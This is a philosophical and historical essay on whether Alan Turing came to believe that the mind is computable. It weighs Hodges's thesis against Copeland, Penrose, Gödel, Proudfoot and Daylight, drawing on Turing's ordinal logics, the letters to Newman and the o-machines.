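### Quantum mechanics and common sense

Hodges thinks that Turing's confidence in machine intelligence peaked in 1950. In a BBC radio talk the next year, "Can Digital Computers Think?", Turing again said that a computer could imitate the brain, but this time he added the condition that the brain's behaviour must be "in principle predictable by calculation". He mentioned that Sir Arthur Eddington, a physicist he had read as a young man, had argued that quantum mechanics makes such prediction impossible even in theory. In his 2002 lecture, Hodges calls this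 the only sentence in Turing's work that points to something physical that Turing machines may not be able to capture.

In standard quantum mechanics, a system changes predictably until someone measures it. It then jumps to one of several possible results, and the theory gives only the probability of each. Physicists call this jump reduction, and they still disagree about when and how it happens. This randomness need not have worried Turing, because if the brain makes random choices, a computer could make its own and still give the right sort of answer, as in the example of π. Hodges thinks it significant that Turing did not make this reply in 1951, but he also notes that Turing attributed the objection to Eddington and did not endorse it.

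Turing returned to the subject in 1953 and 1954, when he wrote to Robin Gandy, his student and friend, about his attempts to devise a quantum mechanics of his own. He had noticed that, according to the standard theory, continual observation would prevent a system from changing. Over a very short time, the chance that a measurement will find the system changed is roughly proportional to the square of the time. If we measure ten times as often, each interval is a tenth as long, so the chance of a change in each interval falls to a hundredth. With ten times as many intervals, the overall chance falls to about a tenth. If we measure often enough, the system will almost certainly stay as it was. Gandy, in a letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called this "the Turing Paradox". He and Turing put it to one or two theoretical physicists, who dismissed it, saying that continual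 observation is impossible.

The last sign of doubt is in a popular article on unsolvable problems that Turing published in 1954. According to Hodges, Turing rather lamely concluded from Gödel's theorem that people need "common sense" to interpret formal systems, and did not claim that a machine could have it too. Hodges suspects that Turing was never completely sure he had dealt with the problem.

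That may be so, but the phrase "common sense" is weak evidence for it. Turing had used the same phrase in the 1948 report, where he imagined training a person to be nothing more than a universal machine. Such a person would have no common sense and obey the most ridiculous orders. Turing then asked how one might change the training to produce a more normal mind. He could therefore believe that common sense goes beyond obeying instructions and still expect a machine to acquire it.

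Hodges compares Turing's worries with Penrose's because Penrose's case against computable minds also depends on Gödel's theorem and reduction. Penrose thinks that reduction only looks random. In his view it follows some undiscovered law that no computer could simulate, and the brain uses this when people understand something. He rejects the argument from mistakes because he believes that mathematical truths exist independently of us and that human slips therefore matter little.

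Penrose also does not think that an oracle would explain mathematical insight. In *On Attempting to Model the Mathematical Mind*, Penrose (2016) considers a "cautious oracle", which is always right when it answers but sometimes declines to answer or goes on trying for ever. Turing, by contrast, wanted his machine to risk a wrong answer when it would otherwise give none. Penrose thinks that a cautious oracle seems rather more like a human mathematician than a Turing machine does, but he finds that a diagonal argument limits it too.

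Turing never connected Gödel's theorem with quantum mechanics. According to Hodges, he shared with Penrose the belief that a theory of mind has to deal with both. But Hodges thinks that Turing, unlike Penrose, was probably hoping for a new theory in which reduction is predictable. Eddington's objection would then fail, and a computer could in principle calculate what a brain will do. That reading fits the direction of Turing's work since the war. It also fits the broadcast, where he treated unpredictability as an obstacle to imitating the brain, not as a possible explanation of insight. But the remarks that Gandy passed on are about physics and don't mention the brain, so we can only guess at Turing's purpose. Hodges says that "we cannot tell", and that Turing's ideas might have led in new directions.

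## Do other scholars accept that Turing changed his mind?

Jack Copeland rejects the idea that Turing changed his mind. In *The Mathematical Objection*, a 2008 lecture text, he says there is "no textual evidence whatever" for the change Hodges describes. He finds Turing's papers of 1936 and 1939 perfectly consistent with the post-war ones, and thinks the later work develops the earlier ideas.

Hodges already accepts that Turing left no direct record of a change. Copeland's point about consistency counts only against the bolder version of Hodges's thesis, in which Turing first agreed with Gödel. If Turing had no settled opinion in 1938 about what the brain does when someone has an intuition, he had no earlier view for his later papers to contradict.

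### The letters to Newman

Copeland's best wartime evidence is a pair of letters that Turing wrote to Max Newman in about 1940, which Copeland printed in *The Essential Turing*. Turing sent one of them from the Crown at Shenley Brook End, near Bletchley Park. Newman had apparently suggested "inspiration" as a better word than "intuition", but Turing kept his own. He then wrote that logicians had learned in the 1930s not to expect a method that settles which formulae a system proves, or a system that covers every method of proof. Mathematicians hit on a proof and then check it, he said, so they need many methods of checking. Turing said he was thinking of this kind of idea when he wrote about ordinal logics.

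In the other letter, Turing replied to Newman's remark that formal logic must be about finding proofs that a machine can check. If Newman meant one fixed machine, Turing wrote, then "we simply have to get used to the technique of this machine" and accept that some problems will never have an answer. He preferred to imagine many machines, each allowing a different set of proofs. Choosing a suitable machine can bring what is provable as close as one likes to what is true. The choice takes intuition, although one can also use intuition to look for the proof directly.

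In Copeland's reading of this letter, the specific role of intuition is to select the machine, and everything after that is mechanical. He says the letters provide no evidence that Turing changed his view, "quite the reverse".

But both letters date from before the supposed change, so they can't show that Turing still held the same view in 1942 or 1945. They do show that shortly before 1941 he thought mathematicians need intuition to get beyond any fixed machine, and he still didn't say how a brain produces it. Hodges finds much the same attitude in the thesis. If anything, the letters help Hodges a little, because they bring the evidence of an open mind two years closer to his date for the change.

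### Peter Hilton's testimony

Copeland also put Hodges's account to Peter Hilton, a mathematician who had worked on naval Enigma with Turing and become a close friend. Hilton replied that if Turing's thinking was changing so dramatically at the time, "he concealed the fact very effectively".

Hilton is usually said to have arrived at Bletchley Park in January 1942. If so, he didn't know Turing in 1940 and couldn't have noticed a change of mind in 1941. His testimony would count against a dramatic change later in the war, and Hodges has sometimes said only that the change happened "in the course of the war". But even then, a colleague might easily not notice that someone had changed his mind about whether brains do anything uncomputable.

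Hilton made another criticism, which doesn't depend on when he arrived. Hodges had written that people at Bletchley Park "carried out mechanical methods unthinkingly", with amazing and unforeseen results. Hilton said he would never have described the work on naval Enigma that way. This matters because Hodges thinks the success of unthinking methods helped persuade Turing that the mind is computable. Turing's scoring system did replace some hunches with addition, but the people using it evidently still had to do a lot of thinking.

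### The multi-machine picture

Copeland has his own account of how Turing's ideas fit together, which he calls the multi-machine picture. In this picture, a mind is equivalent to some Turing machine at each stage of its development, but the machine changes from stage to stage.

A student who accepts only the axioms of ordinary arithmetic, the system called L0 earlier, and looks for proofs by going through them in order is equivalent to a machine that will never prove "L0 is consistent". If she later comes to accept that statement and adds it to her axioms, she can prove something that the old machine could not. She may still be a machine, but a different one, with its own Gödel sentence. According to Copeland, this was Turing's answer to the mathematical objection and the reason he wrote in 1950 that there may always be a cleverer machine.

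In the thesis and the letters, Turing used the word "intuition" for whatever takes the student from one machine to the next, and left it unexplained. After the war he stopped using the word and wrote about learning instead. Copeland thinks Turing was now trying to explain how the student makes this step. Hodges also notices that intuition disappears from Turing's writing, but he takes this as a sign that Turing had given up the idea that intuition might be uncomputable.

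Copeland can trace one theme through Turing's work, the invention of new methods. It appears even in the 1936 paper, where Turing described an uncomputable sequence of 0s and 1s that records which machines print for ever. He added that, as far as anyone knew, one might be able to calculate any number of its figures if one found "an essentially new method" from time to time. The mathematician in his 1947 lecture also looks for new methods of proof. In a talk of about 1951, Turing called mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of the power to find an entirely new method. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini discussed the 1936 passage in 2003, and he too drew attention to Turing's picture of many machines.

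This is better evidence of continuity than Hilton's testimony. It also qualifies Hodges's claim that in 1936 Turing considered only a mind following a definite method, because Turing briefly looks beyond such a mind in the passage about new methods. But he could have kept saying that mathematicians invent new methods while changing his opinion about whether a computable process in the brain produces them.

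Copeland suggests that Turing may not have changed that opinion either. He connects Turing's remarks with what Gödel called the rationalistic attitude, the belief that mathematicians can in principle settle every mathematical question. Gödel thought that his theorem alone leaves open whether some machine is equivalent to mathematical intuition, even if nobody could prove that it is. But the theorem and the rationalistic attitude together imply that the mind is not a machine, because any machine would leave some question unsettled. If Turing still held this attitude after the war, Hodges could be wrong about Turing's final view.

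Copeland finds cautious signs of it. In 1948 Turing wrote that human intelligence "seems to be able to find methods of ever-increasing power". But he wrote this while setting out the mathematical objection, which he went on to reject. Two years later he pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free from the limitations of machines. The talk of about 1951 is more awkward for Hodges, because Turing said there, as his own view, that every theorem-proving machine fails in some cases where a mathematician would succeed. He may have meant that one mathematician, as she is now, could succeed wherever any machine fails, in which case she can't be equivalent to a machine. But if he meant only that for each machine there is some mathematician, perhaps one who has learned more, who can do better, every mathematician could still be a machine.

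### One machine or many?

Copeland himself raises a difficulty with the multi-machine picture by quoting Gödel. Gödel discussed a race of theorem-proving machines, each more powerful than the last, and remarked that a single machine can sum up the whole race if the general plan of their development is mechanical.

Suppose our student's rule is to add, every January, the statement that her present axioms are consistent. Although she becomes a new machine each year, a single machine could follow the same rule and do everything she does. It would look for proofs in L0 for a while, then in L1, then in L2, going back to the earlier systems as often as necessary, and it would eventually print everything she could ever prove. Its axioms, taken together, are those of Lω, so neither the machine nor the student, however long she lived, would ever prove that Lω is consistent.

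The student can escape this only if no computable rule governs her changes. So we can accept the whole multi-machine picture and still not know whether Turing thought the mind is computable. If the changes are computable, his later position is the one Hodges describes; otherwise, something uncomputable remains in the mind, in the role Turing had given intuition in 1940. Copeland says that whether the changes are computable remains an open question until we know whether some suitable form of the rationalistic attitude is true.

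He guesses that Turing might have said the uncomputable part comes from randomness, since Turing wanted learning machines to have a random element. Random choices would stop anyone from calculating in advance which machine the student will become, but they wouldn't help her find true axioms. If she chose new axioms by tossing a coin, she would soon choose a false one, so something else would have to tell true axioms from false ones.

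Two of Turing's remarks in 1948 suggest that he thought of the changes as computable. Hodges points out that Turing called talk of a machine changing its own instructions "really a nonsensical form of phraseology", though a convenient one. A computer that rewrites its program still obeys a fixed set of rules, including the rules for rewriting. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing also said that if one settled on definite "teaching policies", one could program these into the computer as well. Pupil and teacher would then form a single computable system, even though the pupil passed through what Copeland would count as many machines. This doesn't show that Turing thought people learn in such a closed system, since they also learn from the world around them. But he had now described how a machine might acquire new methods by computable steps, and there is nothing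 like it in the thesis or the letters.

None of this shows that Turing ever thought the changes were *un*computable, and Hodges's argument is weaker on this point. A computable process in the brain could produce intuitive judgments without the person being aware of it, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out if the process sometimes errs or if nobody can prove that it never does. Turing could therefore have written his whole thesis while believing that the brain is computable. In that case he had no opposing view to give up in 1941, though he may still have become much more interested in what machines can do.

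### Is an o-machine a machine?

Copeland and Hodges have argued at greater length about the o-machines in Turing's thesis, which are Turing machines that can consult an oracle. In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, Copeland takes them to be a new kind of machine. In 1999 he and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argued in *Scientific American* that it might be possible to build one. They imagined an oracle that measures the amount of electricity in a component with infinite precision. In *Machines and Oracles*, Hodges compares this to asking for "the exact width of a cloud".

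The dispute affects whether Turing had to change his mind, because if o-machines are machines, someone could believe both that the mind is a machine and that it does uncomputable things. Turing would then not have needed to give up the idea that intuition is uncomputable before he could believe in intelligent machines.

Hodges replies that o-machines are only partly mechanical. He compares them to the "choice machines" in the 1936 paper, which stop at certain points and wait for a person to decide what they do next. He also complains that Copeland quoted Turing's sentence about the nature of the oracle but left out the ending, where Turing says the oracle cannot be a machine. Turing called the whole device a "machine", so the argument is partly about terminology. But Hodges is right about the oracle itself, and Turing gave no hint that anyone could build one.

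Turing's views after the war matter more here. In a 2000 article that Hodges quotes, Copeland said that Turing's 1950 paper mentions a machine whose behaviour no universal machine can calculate, namely a digital computer with an infinite store and a random element. Hodges answers that the infinite store is only the usual unlimited tape, and that Turing illustrated the random element with the digits of π, which are computable. In an earlier reply, Hodges also notes that Turing didn't include oracles when he classified machines in 1948.

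Copeland is correct that no Turing machine can calculate what a truly random device will do. But in 1950 Turing was content with a computable imitation of randomness, and he never suggested that intelligence depends on the difference. His 1951 broadcast is the one place where he may have worried about it, and there he mentioned quantum mechanics but not oracles. Hodges therefore has the stronger argument here. But his replies predate Copeland's 2008 lecture by several years, so they don't deal with the letters to Newman or with Hilton.

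### Other readings of Turing

Feferman's view that the thesis was a diversion from Turing's main work could undermine Hodges's starting point. Turing was writing under Church, a leading logician, and may have studied uncomputable steps as a good problem in logic, without having any opinion about brains. That would explain most of the thesis, but it would explain less well why Turing added a section about the mental faculties of mathematicians.

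Sieg (2013), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, compares Turing's views with Gödel's and finds both parallels and tensions. Gödel thought that the mind "infinitely surpasses any finite machine". He suggested that although a mind has only finitely many possible states at each stage of its development, the number might grow without limit. This is rather like Copeland's picture of a mind that keeps turning into a new machine, but Gödel took it as a reason to think that minds outdo machines. If Gödel could picture a growing mind in this way and still deny that it is mechanical, then we can't infer from the similar picture in Turing's letters of about 1940 whether Turing thought the mind was mechanical.

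Proudfoot questions whether Turing ended up believing that the mind is computable at all. In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020), she criticises Hodges by name, but the criticism is of his view that the imitation game defines thinking by performance. She emphasises Turing's 1948 remark that whether we consider something intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person may find a machine intelligent, while another, who has discovered the rules it follows, does not. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard what it does as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

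Proudfoot compares this with a philosophical theory of colour, on which a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. If intelligence is similar, no computation is enough to make something intelligent, because the observer's response counts too. She concludes that for Turing "the brain is computational, but not the mind". She may be reading too much into the passage, since Turing could have been describing how people decide what to call intelligent without saying what intelligence is. Even if she is right, Hodges could keep his account by replacing "mind" with "brain", because the change he dates to 1941 concerns what the brain does. The 1948 passage also fits Hodges's account fairly well, because a process that follows rules can seem intelligent to someone who doesn't know the rules, which is close to what he thinks Turing realised during the war.

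Daylight (2023) offers a more radical reading in *True Turing*, arguing that Turing was an idealist both before and after the war. Idealists hold, roughly, that reality is fundamentally mental, and Daylight thinks Turing also doubted that a single fixed system of symbols could capture it. Daylight takes much of the evidence from Hodges's biography, but thinks Hodges presents Turing as mainly a materialist. If Daylight is right, Turing never came to believe that the mind is computable, in 1941 or at any other time.

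The early evidence for this is fairly good. In "Nature of Spirit", Turing wrote, following the Cambridge philosopher John McTaggart, that matter is meaningless without spirit. In 1933 he told a meeting of Cambridge philosophers that a purely logical view of mathematics was inadequate. Daylight also thinks that Turing's mention of choice machines in 1936 reveals his real preference, but the mention is brief and so is weak evidence for that.

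For the post-war years, Daylight relies mainly on the 1948 report, where Turing said that people constantly receive stimuli from outside and come close to being machines without interference only when they concentrate. But a machine can receive such signals and still respond to each by a computable rule. Turing also expected to be able to program at least some of the interference, in the form of teaching, into the same computer as the pupil. Daylight cites Piccinini's conclusion that Turing thought the right kind of digital computer could reproduce human intelligence, and admits that Piccinini's account may not be compatible with *True Turing*.
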